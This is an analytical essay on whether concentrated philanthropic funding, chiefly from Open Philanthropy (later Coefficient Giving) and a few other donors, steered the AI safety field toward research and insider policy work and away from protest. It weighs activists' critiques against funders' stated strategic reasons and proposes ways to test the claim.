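# Did philanthropic funding moderate AI safety tactics? How the channeling hypothesis can be tested

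## The channeling hypothesis and the funders of AI safety

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. The field began in the 2000s with two small research institutes, one in California and one in Oxford, and grew quickly after 2015, mostly on philanthropic money from a few very rich people. For most of the field's history, its members wrote papers, trained researchers, advised officials and worked alongside the companies that build AI. They seldom marched, ran mass campaigns or attacked those companies in public.

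Sociologists of social movements use "channeling" to mean that patrons steer a movement toward moderate tactics by choosing whom and what to fund, whether or not they intend to. The channeling hypothesis for AI safety is that the field would have protested and campaigned more, or sooner, if it had had different funders or more of them. Two rival explanations fit the same broad facts. Funders and groups may have sincerely judged that quiet work would do more good, or academic habits, charity law and worries about careers may have kept the field cautious no matter who paid.

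### Where the hypothesis comes from

The term goes back to *Channeling Black Insurgency*, a 1986 paper by the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert on the foundations and other wealthy patrons of the US Black movement. Some scholars held that elites funded movements to control them, a view that Elkind (2015), in *How Foundations’ Field-Building Helped the Reproductive Health Movement*, traces to Doug McAdam and to Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward. Elites would do this through co-optation, in which a movement gives up its goals and disruptive tactics in return for a place in ordinary politics. Channeling is less deliberate. When a foundation funds moderate, professionally run organizations because it prefers them, for whatever reason, those organizations grow and the movement shifts toward what they do, even if nobody intended to tame it. Elkind notes that Jenkins later described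 foundations' goals as ranging from real support for a movement to social control.

Jenkins and Eckert compared newspaper reports of protest with grant records and found that the money arrived after the protest. According to the lecture slides *Organizational Issues* (2014), which summarize the paper, patrons favored the more moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and gave less after 1973, once disruption had declined. Walker writes in *Beyond Channeling and Professionalization* that most of the money went to professional organizations rather than grassroots groups. But some evidence fits poorly with the idea that elites gave money to quiet protest. A few patrons knowingly funded militant organizations, apparently to help them, and the grants do not seem to have drawn the movement away from its Black Power agenda. Tim Bartley's 2007 study of forest certification complicates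 that idea further, because it describes foundations helping to build a system in which disruptive protest against companies and negotiated standards sometimes reinforced each other. Elkind reads the study as showing that foundations paid for some of the disruption, while Walker summarizes it as showing that they backed certification over groups that might boycott timber companies.

### Conversion, selective growth and anticipation

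The claim that funding moderated a field can mean several things, and each would produce different evidence. In a hypothetical example, six volunteers start a group called Brakeline in 2021 to demonstrate outside AI companies' offices and demand a halt to training larger models.

Conversion means that a group changes its tactics because of a funder. Suppose a foundation gives Brakeline a grant in 2022 that covers four-fifths of its budget. Within a year, Brakeline has hired a policy director, stopped holding demonstrations and started publishing briefing papers. The grant may have caused these changes, or the volunteers may have already tired of demonstrating and then looked for a sympathetic funder. To tell which happened, an investigator needs the group's internal papers from before and after the grant, and preferably the funder's as well.

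Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, compared the board minutes of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from 1911 to 1940 with the archive of its biggest funder, the Garland Fund. By 1925 the NAACP was badly short of money and had no other likely large donor for its campaign against lynching and mob violence. The Garland Fund then tied the largest donation the organization had ever received to a different issue, segregated education. Francis calls the result "movement capture" and argues that the fund was a principal cause of the NAACP's change of agenda. Her case concerns the choice of issue more than tactics, but it shows how much documentation a convincing claim of conversion requires.

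Selective growth means that moderate groups receive funding and grow while others stay small or shut down, so the field becomes more moderate without any group changing its tactics. In this version, Brakeline gets no grant and keeps demonstrating with six people. A research institute that also began in 2021 with six staff wins a series of grants and employs 40 people by 2024. Demonstrators made up half of the people in these two groups in 2021. By 2024 their share is 6 out of 46, or 13 percent, and it falls to zero if Brakeline shuts down.

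If a researcher asks the institute's staff whether funders pressured them, they will truthfully say no. Detecting selective growth requires a list of every group that existed, including those that failed. Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues (2017) used such a list in *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement*, combining an inventory of US environmental organizations with data on foundation grants between 1961 and 2000. They found that the grants favored groups that avoided protest. This establishes the foundations' preference, but not whether the groups that did protest would have grown with funding.

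Anticipation means that people alter what they say, or never found a group, because they expect funders to disapprove. In this case, Brakeline is never founded. Its would-be founder drafts a plan for demonstrations, hears from friends that no grantmaker would fund it, and registers a research institute instead. The public record shows only the institute, with no grant that changed its plans and no rejected application. Funders may not have objected to demonstrations at all. Elkind describes a milder form of this process in earlier movements, where the mere availability of money for professional organizations encouraged groups to hire staff and adopt hierarchies. Direct evidence of anticipation has to come from the people concerned, through interviews, old drafts or anonymous surveys. There may also be indirect evidence if protest groups form within months of a funder with different preferences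 appearing, since some of their founders were probably waiting for such a funder.

These processes can all run at once, but a change in funding would have a different effect under each. If conversion explains most of the moderation, a group that loses its grant, or replaces it with small donations from the public, should become freer to return to its old tactics. Under selective growth, protest stays marginal until someone funds it, no matter how tolerant existing funders say they are. Under anticipation, a credible statement from a large funder that it welcomes campaigners could change behavior before that funder makes any grants.

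### Inside and outside tactics

Inside tactics are research, advice to officials, staff placements and cooperation with AI companies. Around the end of 2020, the largest AI safety grantmaker, then called Open Philanthropy, opened its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* with an example of how such work can succeed. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the nuclear arsenal of the disintegrating Soviet Union. Ash Carter and his co-authors presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting arranged by Carnegie's president, and Carter then helped the senators' staff draft a bill. The program that followed had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. None of these steps required mass mobilization. In AI, the equivalents include a think tank's briefing for a congressional committee, a fellowship that places a specialist in a government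 office, and a safety researcher's job inside an AI company.

Outside tactics are protest, mass campaigning, public pressure on companies and open demands for a halt to AI development. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, which the AI newsletter Transformer published in November 2025, describes a range of them. PauseAI, a network of local groups founded in 2023 by the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, holds small, lawful demonstrations outside company offices and calls for a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems. Stop AI, founded in 2024, practices civil disobedience. In February 2025, police arrested three of its protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to PauseAI, Stop AI's founders started a separate group because PauseAI's leaders would not allow illegal actions.

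"Moderate" here describes tactics, not aims. ControlAI, a campaign group that grew out of the AI startup Conjecture, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, which is one of the most radical demands in the field. But its tactics are mostly moderate. It organizes no demonstrations, and its staff meet British legislators one by one. Transformer considers ControlAI's most notable achievement to be a statement on extinction risk signed by members of both houses of Parliament. Conversely, a crowd outside a company's office that asks only for the publication of safety test results is using outsider tactics to make a modest demand. A single group can also use both kinds of tactics, as ControlAI did when it hired a blimp to fly over the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

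The boundary depends partly on the target. Elkind's case is the coalition of women's health advocates that changed the United Nations' population policy in 1994. With help from foundations and without protest, the coalition disrupted a highly formal process by bringing excluded groups into it. Lobbying that looks tame to outsiders can be very unwelcome to the institution being lobbied, so counting only demonstrations would understate the pressure a movement exerts.

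### The funders

The largest source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, across many causes, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff and relies on Coefficient Giving, whose staff investigate and recommend grants. Good Ventures supplies most of the money. Moskovitz and Tuna co-founded Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It changed its name as part of an effort to serve other donors as well, who can now put money into particular funds. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports.

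Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date Open Philanthropy's AI risk program to 2016 and call the organization the field's main grantmaker, with $330 million in grants by 2023. The money paid for technical research, training for young researchers, conferences, and policy institutes such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Critics say the grant helped speed up AI development; defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety.

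Open Philanthropy's own list of its AI governance grants from 2015 to 2020 has 37 entries. Most are for research at universities, think tanks and institutes. The others include grants to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and to two organizations that do advocacy, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. No protest group is on the list, but this is weak evidence of a preference because PauseAI and Stop AI did not yet exist. Open Philanthropy also tended to find grantees through its own research instead of waiting for applications. A group that its staff never approached would have no rejection letter, which makes selective growth harder to trace.

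The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and invested early in AI companies. In each funding round, several outside recommenders recruited by the fund estimate how much good each additional amount of money would do at each applicant. A computer simulation uses their estimates to propose a division of the budget, and Tallinn makes the final decision. The procedure is designed to favor applicants that at least one recommender finds exciting over applicants that everyone finds acceptable. In principle, this gives an unusual group a better chance than it would have with a committee that seeks consensus. The fund is known for supporting small research organizations and the institutions of the rationalist community, an online subculture devoted to clear reasoning. Much of early AI safety came from this community.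 Recipients have included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered the field, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong.

The Future of Life Institute is a campaigner as well as a funder. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark co-founded it, and its early money included a $10 million gift from Elon Musk in 2015. Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, also lists a grant to the institute in every year from 2015 to 2018. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens worth several hundred million dollars, which made it far less reliant on other grantmakers. Its own leadership decides how to spend the money. The institute pays for research and journalism, but it is best known for the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems. An organization can thus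 take money from Open Philanthropy and later, with its own fortune, make a public demand that Open Philanthropy's other grantees avoided. It is unclear whether the fortune made the difference, because ChatGPT was also released between the grants and the letter.

The Long-Term Future Fund is much smaller. It pools donations from many people sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and it has also received money from Open Philanthropy. A small committee of fund managers, most of them active in the field, picks the recipients. The fund is known for modest grants to individuals, such as a few months' salary for someone who wants to learn AI safety research. These grants matter for anticipation because they reach people who are still deciding what kind of work to do.

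The newest donors are founders and employees of AI companies, above all Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Their wealth is in company stock that has risen enormously in value, and some have pledged large parts of it to charity. Each donor can choose alone where to give, follow an adviser or give through an existing grantmaker. As a group, they are not yet known for funding one kind of work. But their wealth depends on the success of the firms that protesters want to restrain, so they may make the pool of funders more varied without broadening the range of tactics that funders favor.

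These funders' reach in the field extends beyond research grants. In its guide to the protest groups, Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that the Future of Life Institute supports its publisher. The guide also reports that ControlAI's published strategy includes more than 500 words of criticism of Open Philanthropy.

### The pattern to be explained

Before 2023 AI safety had little public campaigning. Campos and Schiff contrast it with the climate and animal welfare movements, which early on presented their causes as social problems that ordinary people could act on. AI safety presented its cause as a technical problem for researchers, which left the public with little to do. Even after the first protest groups formed, Campos and Schiff judged the movement very small and made up overwhelmingly of experts. By late 2026 AI safety had a visible protest movement,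 with separate organizations, rival tactics and a record of arrests. Much of this movement is suspicious of the older, grant-funded part of the field or openly hostile to it. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester took the stage at an effective altruism conference to denounce the speaker and the audience.

Growing public awareness of AI can explain part of the change without any appeal to funding. Until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people outside the field had any reason to think about advanced AI, so a mass campaign would have struggled to find supporters. The lack of public campaigning in those years is therefore weak evidence for channeling. The years after 2022 are more informative, because public concern then existed and groups could choose whether to mobilize it.

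The sequence also differs from the one Jenkins and Eckert studied. Black protest came first and the foundations followed, so patrons had a militant movement to steer. In AI safety, the large funders were in place for years before anyone organized a demonstration, so there were hardly any protest groups to convert. If funding did moderate the field in that period, it must have worked mainly by influencing which groups grew and which never started, the two forms of channeling that leave the fewest records.

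## The case that concentrated funding moderated the field

People who hold this view argue that one very large funder and a handful of smaller ones, all close to the same community, made the field quieter through ordinary decisions about whom to support. They seldom accuse funders of buying silence. The most detailed statement of the view comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025 after the main funders turned it down. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts, he argues that the field has more policy ideas than it can use and far too few people urging politicians to adopt them. He blames grantmakers' backgrounds and habits more than their motives.

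### How funding could moderate a field without anyone intending it

Moderation may start with who reads the applications. A grantmaker who used to write research papers can judge a research proposal herself, but she has to rely on others to judge a lobbyist's skill. Green-Lowe thinks this tilts decisions toward research even when grantmakers try to be fair. Friendship may add to the tilt, because the field is small. At the Long-Term Future Fund, according to one of its managers, the norm is to step aside from decisions about a romantic partner and probably a close friend, but only to disclose weaker ties. Open Philanthropy acknowledged a similar danger in 2016, when it wrote that its approach could leave many decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people".

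A refusal by the dominant funder can then influence other donors. Suppose that Brakeline, the hypothetical protest group, applies to a small donor who thinks there is a 50 percent chance it is worth funding. The donor knows that the dominant funder has turned Brakeline down, and that it turns down 40 percent of worthwhile groups and 80 percent of the rest. The donor's estimate should therefore fall to about 33 percent. That inference is sound if the refusal reflected Brakeline's quality. If the funder rejects every group that demonstrates, to protect its own reputation, the refusal carries no information about quality, but a donor who doesn't know this will still lower their estimate. The next donor may then see two refusals and treat them as independent opinions.

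The field's institutions make this plausible. Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals told applicants that a strong application might attract money from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists, so a single team's rejection may have cut an applicant off from many donors at once. But nobody has shown that donors turned away a protest group because Open Philanthropy had done so. Five funders rejected Green-Lowe's organization, but each could have independently found it weak. One recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told him that they had mainly deferred to "DC people", which is evidence of deference, but not to Open Philanthropy.

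Applicants also learn what funders want. When a funder publishes no scoring system, their best guide is the list of projects it has already funded. If most of those are research, a founder who needs a salary will probably propose research. Gabriel Alfour, who designed the lobbying plan of the campaign group ControlAI, describes something like this in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026). To get its funding started, ControlAI ran short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes. It began a sustained campaign about extinction only after raising money for it.

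A funder can also disadvantage campaigns without holding any opinion about protest. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues that funders treat repetition as redundancy. A grantmaker who looks for novelty will tend to choose a research institute, which can offer something new in every application, over a campaign, which mostly repeats the same message to more people.

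Finally, people take the jobs that are available. Alfour lists options for people worried about extinction: a technical person can join an AI company's safety team or an organization that tests models, a policy specialist can join a think tank, and a philanthropist can fund any of these. He writes that each choice is defensible, but that none involves telling legislators plainly that AI could kill everyone. These organizations can also have far more money than protest groups. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a technical safety organization, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 in three years on a protest network in more than 15 countries.

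These processes could reinforce one another. Green-Lowe describes a typical grantmaker's career as a few years of AI safety research, then work inside effective altruism, then a job on a grantmaking team. Research funding thus produces the researchers who later assess grants. Over a decade, a slight initial preference could become a strong one even if no funder ever objected to a demonstration.

### Green-Lowe's counts

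To measure the imbalance, Green-Lowe sorted staff at US organizations that work on AI governance into researchers and advocates, using job titles from the organizations' websites and sometimes employees' LinkedIn pages. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations associates, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocates. He split managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors, and organizations that mainly recruit people or raise money. This gave him 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

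The ratio depends on whom he counted, but not enough for advocates to outnumber researchers. He excluded the ten people at his own organization because they were about to lose their jobs. If all ten counted as advocates, the ratio would be 3.1 to one. He also excluded British institutes, and adding the 64 research posts at the three he mentions would raise the ratio to 4.8 to one. When he allowed for researchers who spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, he still got almost three to one. Outsiders cannot easily check his classifications, because he made what he calls snap judgments about who works on AI governance and kept his list semi-private, as some organizations prefer a low profile.

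Green-Lowe's definition of advocacy poses a bigger problem for the channeling hypothesis, because it includes inside tactics such as briefing congressional staff. A field could employ ten government relations associates for every researcher and never hold a demonstration. His ratio therefore supports the weaker claim that the field neglected political persuasion, rather than the claim that it avoided confrontation. He also didn't compare the ratio across organizations with different funders, or with the ratio in another field such as climate policy. Without such a comparison, three or four researchers per advocate could result from skewed funding or be normal for a young, technical field. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives the same figure of 3.6, but it presumably comes from Green-Lowe and so doesn't confirm his count.

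He then examined the staff of five funders: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures. He counted people as experts in political advocacy if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including some experience persuading others to adopt a position. Only one person clearly qualified. Green-Lowe counted five borderline cases as half an expert each, and ten people with roughly a year's experience as 15 percent of an expert each, which brought the total to five. He used a similar method to count 19 people with academic-style research backgrounds, almost four for every advocacy expert.

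Four of those five experts come from adding up fractions, so the result is fragile. The ratio falls to 2.2 if the borderline cases count as full experts and not as researchers, and rises to 8.6 if they count only as researchers. Green-Lowe also included jobs that Longview had not yet filled and left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders.

Even an exact count of grantmakers' past careers would not show whether those careers affected their decisions. A better test would compare how former researchers and former advocates rate the same applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several recommenders to assess the same applicants, so its records might allow this comparison.

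Green-Lowe's third finding is that the main funders applied no formal criteria to most AI governance applications. He compared them with counties he had helped to award grants for homelessness services, where a written rubric gave a rehousing program up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged. Open Philanthropy's rejection of his AI group mentioned factors such as the group's political skill, but included no scores, weights or benchmarks. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter. Its managers rate applications from −5 to +5, and the fund supports those with a high enough average, but each manager decides what the ratings should measure. When Green-Lowe asked one manager about formal criteria, the manager replied that no functional fund had them.

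Open Philanthropy's informal judgment still has standards, since it publishes a list of considerations for these grants, including track record, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness, and weighs them "holistically". Green-Lowe found no fixed weights or scores. Most of his evidence also comes from the experience of one rejected applicant, although he sent the funders drafts and corrected errors they pointed out. His finding makes it more believable that applicants imitate past grantees, since they had little other guidance. But informal judgment doesn't necessarily favor moderate groups. Former campaigners on a grantmaking team could use the same freedom to favor campaigns, and a rubric that awarded points for papers published or meetings held might favor professional organizations even more.

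### ControlAI's criticism of Open Philanthropy

ControlAI makes a harsher charge, about strategy more than procedure. Its *Designing the DIP* explains the thinking behind the Direct Institutional Plan, its campaign for a ban on superintelligence. The group calls Open Philanthropy's approach "undemocratic". It says Open Philanthropy expected superintelligence soon and tried to ensure that people it considered responsible would build it, while ordinary citizens heard little about the danger and had no chance to decide what to do about it.

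ControlAI gives three examples. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder. Karnofsky and the FTX Future Fund, a charity run by a former Open Philanthropy employee, then helped allies found Anthropic. In Washington, Open Philanthropy spent more than $80 million on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose fellows later took government jobs, and paid to start the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

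The evidence is stronger for some parts of this case than for others. Fortune (2025) reports that Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. The Future Fund, however, only began work in 2022, after Anthropic was founded. The investment of $500 million in Anthropic by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, is better documented as a link. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, has said that the fellowship pursues no particular policy goals, does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk and does not steer fellows to particular congressional offices.

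If ControlAI is right, Open Philanthropy chose inside tactics because it believed they would work. That choice could still have channeled the field if groups that would otherwise have chosen differently adopted the funder's strategy to get its money. ControlAI documents that strategy in some detail but names no group that gave up a campaign for a grant. It also traces the habit of keeping quiet about extinction to the earliest plans for dealing with superintelligence, which came before Open Philanthropy's AI program. If so, the money may have preserved a preference the field already had. ControlAI also competes for donors with the organizations it criticizes, so it is not a neutral source.

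### The argument from Anthropic shares

Another version of the case rests on the funder's own investments. Moskovitz, the largest source of AI safety grants, was one of Anthropic's earliest investors. A halt to AI development would probably make that investment worth much less. Grantees know this, so they may criticize Anthropic less, or push for rules that suit it, without anyone asking them to.

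On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, The New York Times reported that Moskovitz's stake in the company was worth billions of dollars, in an article excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). That figure is imprecise but plausible given Anthropic's size. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) gives the company's market value at the end of that day as $1.75 trillion, so a 0.2% holding would be worth $3.5 billion. Moskovitz had also been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board.

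Some grantmakers have personal as well as financial ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and has since joined the company, as have other Open Philanthropy staff. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a departing employee explained his decision to accept Anthropic shares. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford for the shares to lose value, but recognized "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". Even if they own no stock, grantmakers with friends, relatives and former colleagues at a company may find it hard to support people who demonstrate outside its offices.

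Moskovitz has responded that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing". Their spokesman told The New York Times that the couple had transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, but he declined to name the nonprofit. The transfer removes the most obvious motive, personal gain, but a charity that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away when the price rises. Outsiders cannot judge how much this matters for AI safety without knowing which charity it is and what it plans to fund.

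Moskovitz also said on the day of the listing that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down, which would be surprising if his main concern were the share price. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had earlier responded to critics of its AI grants in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum post, where he wrote that organizations it funded regularly advocated policies that almost every leading AI company seemed to oppose. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the funder protects companies from regulation, but a weaker one to the claim that it moderates tactics, since a think tank can propose an unwelcome law without mobilizing anyone.

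Timing is also a problem for the argument. AI safety was already a field of researchers and advisers when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, only five years before its listing, so shares in the company cannot explain why the field started out that way. They might help to explain why the field changed so slowly after 2022, when public concern had grown and the shares had become valuable.

The financial connection is also broadening. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies will increasingly depend on those companies' valuations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that would-be buyers of Anthropic shares had trouble finding employees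 willing to sell, so these ties may last. But they have not prevented conflict so far. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

### What this view predicts

If funding moderated the field, a group should become more confrontational after it loses or outgrows the dominant funder. The rival explanations predict no such change, because a group that sincerely believes in quiet work will continue it whoever the funder is, and charity law, academic habits and career worries stay the same when the donor changes. For the prediction to succeed, the funding has to change before the tactics do, since a funder might also drop a group for having already become confrontational.

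Even a promising case such as ControlAI can be hard to interpret. According to Alfour, the group first raised money for a long campaign, then tried conventional methods, and only then began telling legislators bluntly about extinction. ControlAI reports that it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year and built a coalition of over 110 UK lawmakers. The sequence suggests that secure funding made the group bolder. But Alfour says the group made the final change because conventional methods had produced unclear results, and learning from results is expected under the sincere-judgment explanation. The group's later success, if it is one, cannot show which explanation is right.

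The view also predicts that, among groups of the same age, country and legal form, those that get 80 percent of their income from the dominant funder will be more moderate than those that get 20 percent. Staff at the more dependent groups should also hold private opinions that are more confrontational than what they publish, and this gap should be wider than at independent groups. Career worries could also produce a gap, but there would be little reason for that gap to grow with dependence on the funder.

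The argument from Anthropic shares leads to the narrower prediction that groups that depend on Moskovitz's money should criticize Anthropic less than OpenAI for similar conduct, and that this gap should be larger than at groups without such a donor. Tallinn is a useful comparison because he also invested early in Anthropic. He has defended investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, arguing that prominent founders can easily raise money elsewhere and that his giving grows with his wealth. If groups that rely on Tallinn campaign openly against AI companies while those that rely on Moskovitz do not, Anthropic shares are a poor explanation for the difference, and grantmakers' backgrounds or strategy are more likely causes.

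## The case that funders and groups chose moderation on its merits

Funders say they backed quiet work because they expected it to do more good. They say they turned groups away because the proposals were not strong enough or another funder was a better fit. Luke Muehlhauser, who has led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy and its successor, Coefficient Giving, has defended this account. He knows how his team made its decisions, but he has an interest in justifying them.

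### Muehlhauser's account of the funder's policy

In his late 2024 forum post answering critics of the AI grants, Muehlhauser wrote that most guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy refused a project were wrong. Often, he said, the staff thought the project was good but had other priorities that quarter. He also wrote that grantees often disagreed with one another and sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies. He said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Several grantees regularly criticized AI companies, and he thought such criticism was too rare.

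If this is right, Open Philanthropy did not make agreement a condition of funding. But its tolerance of disagreement over policy is weak evidence that it would tolerate protests or mass campaigns. A grantee that ran either and had its grant renewed would be better evidence.

In another post, Muehlhauser responded to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who warns that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Yudkowsky suspected that people in effective altruism used milder language largely because of what they could say in polite company. Muehlhauser replied that since 2010 he too had thought that everyone would probably die or lose power if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions. He wrote that they differed over how confident anyone can be about technologies nobody yet understands. He wanted people with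 the more extreme view to argue for it "loudly and repeatedly", because he saw a lack of political will as the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

Even so, he thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, AI companies' own safety policies, and export controls on chips. He thought public argument might be necessary but was a small part of the work.

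These examples don't show that quiet work was the better investment, because the field put nearly all its money into quiet work. Suppose quiet work receives 97% of the money and produces 90% of the progress. If campaigning produces the other 10% with 3% of the money, a dollar spent on campaigning achieves about 3.6 times as much as a dollar spent on quiet work. The real figures are unknown and would be hard to estimate even with good records, because a public campaign can make officials more willing to listen to a quiet adviser who later gets the credit.

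### The strategic arguments for caution

Open Philanthropy's leaders worried that publicity could do harm long before anyone asked them to fund a protest. In 2016, Karnofsky warned in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that raising the profile of AI risk could lead to crude or inaccurate media coverage, and then to premature or counterproductive regulation. He thought this had already happened to some degree. He also believed philanthropy was especially good at giving new fields steady support over many years. He could not have invented these reasons to excuse rejecting protest groups, because those groups did not yet exist.

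Muehlhauser also raised a more basic doubt in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), written for people who give great weight to humanity's long-term future. After hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, he had found very little agreement about which goals would do more good than harm. They disagreed even about whether slower AI progress would reduce the risk. He therefore favored research that might settle such questions, along with training and careers that would put capable people in influential positions later.

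This is a good reason to hesitate before paying for a campaign to slow AI down. Suppose a successful campaign would do 100 units of good if slower progress is safer and 80 units of harm if it is more dangerous, and a funder thinks there is a 55 percent chance that it is safer. The campaign's expected value is 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 80, or 19. If research settled the question first, the funder would pay for the campaign only if slower progress turned out to be safer, and the expected value would rise to 55.

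However, if delay halves a campaign's potential effects, good and bad, waiting is worth 27.5 when the research settles the question and 9.5 when it does not, so the research needs a better than 53 percent chance of success to justify the delay. Muehlhauser gave little reason to expect such odds. He and others had attempted this kind of research for years, and it was not clear that the field understood its options much better than before. Patience was therefore easier to defend in 2016, when Karnofsky was planning for decades of work, than it is for someone who expects transformative AI within a few years.

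Campaigns can also make AI safety partisan, so that one party opposes it because the other supports it. In *The flood*, Leicht describes a related problem with a broad coalition that includes child safety groups, labor unions and right-wing populists. The coalition is good at resisting a federal override of state AI laws, but most of its members would reject a deal that gave up those laws in return for narrow federal safety rules. Leicht suspects that this approach frightened off co-sponsors of a federal bill, but he does not claim to know how many.

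A former staff member of the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that Green-Lowe ran, replies that AI is becoming a political issue anyway. The politics that result from advocacy should therefore be compared with those that would develop if safety advocates stayed out. The group tried to limit polarization by building relationships with offices in both parties, although nobody has measured whether this worked.

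Advocates can also lock in bad rules. Congress seldom repeals a law, so a poorly designed safety regime could last for decades. Green-Lowe cites the same fact as a reason to lobby Congress, since a good law would last too. Drafters can reduce the danger by adding an expiry date or requiring Congress to renew the law. This risk is a reason to draft bills carefully, and lobbyists and policy institutes influence the text of bills more directly than demonstrators do.

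Another worry is that weak advocates will use up officials' attention. Green-Lowe estimates that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a poor presentation might displace a better one. The former staff member doubts that groups working for the same cause compete in this way. He points to Representative Bill Foster, who toured the Center for AI Policy's demonstrations of AI risks and has since attended other AI safety events. One legislator is weak evidence, especially since Foster may already have been interested. But even if the worry is sound, it applies mainly to meetings, so it may explain why a funder preferred research to lobbying but not why it preferred lobbying to protest.

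Concern for credibility best explains a preference for quiet tactics. Officials with little time rely on reputation, and a demand that sounds absurd to them may discredit everyone who seems to be on the same side. Some research on social movements also supports the opposite effect, in which radicals make moderates look reasonable, but the findings are mixed.

Advocates' experience with AI is mixed as well. Green-Lowe reports that congressional staff tended to respond to a proposed ban or pause on superintelligence research with "blank stares" and end the meeting quickly, but invited his group back when it proposed mandatory safety audits. Alfour, whose plan guides ControlAI's lobbying, argues in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that policy organizations care too much about respectability because they assume officials have heard the case and need persuading. He thinks most officials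 have never heard it.

Green-Lowe's experience partly supports Alfour, since many of the staffers he met had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. Green-Lowe's group spoke openly about those risks and moderated only what it asked Congress to do. His evidence therefore supports making modest demands, at least in Washington, but not staying silent about extinction.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the field often put closed-door discussion ahead of public engagement "for what seemed like good strategic reasons", and blames the field's insularity for its distance from the public. Both claims can be true, because people may sincerely believe an argument that few of their colleagues have reason to challenge.

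### Too few good proposals, or too little time

Muehlhauser says good proposals have been scarcer than money. He wrote in his 2021 post that his team had struggled since about 2015 to find AI governance grants that promised enough benefit per dollar. If few people with the right skills wanted to run a campaign, even a sympathetic funder would have had few campaigns to support.

But a funder affects which proposals it receives. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, listed six subject areas, including law, international governance and policies for AI companies. All six were about research or policy development. Coefficient Giving generally preferred researchers who worked with established institutions and discouraged applications to create new organizations with broad aims. It was willing to consider exceptional projects outside the six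 areas, so Brakeline, the hypothetical protest group, could have applied, but its founders would have had little reason to think they should. A shortage of campaign proposals under these rules is therefore poor evidence of how many people wanted to campaign.

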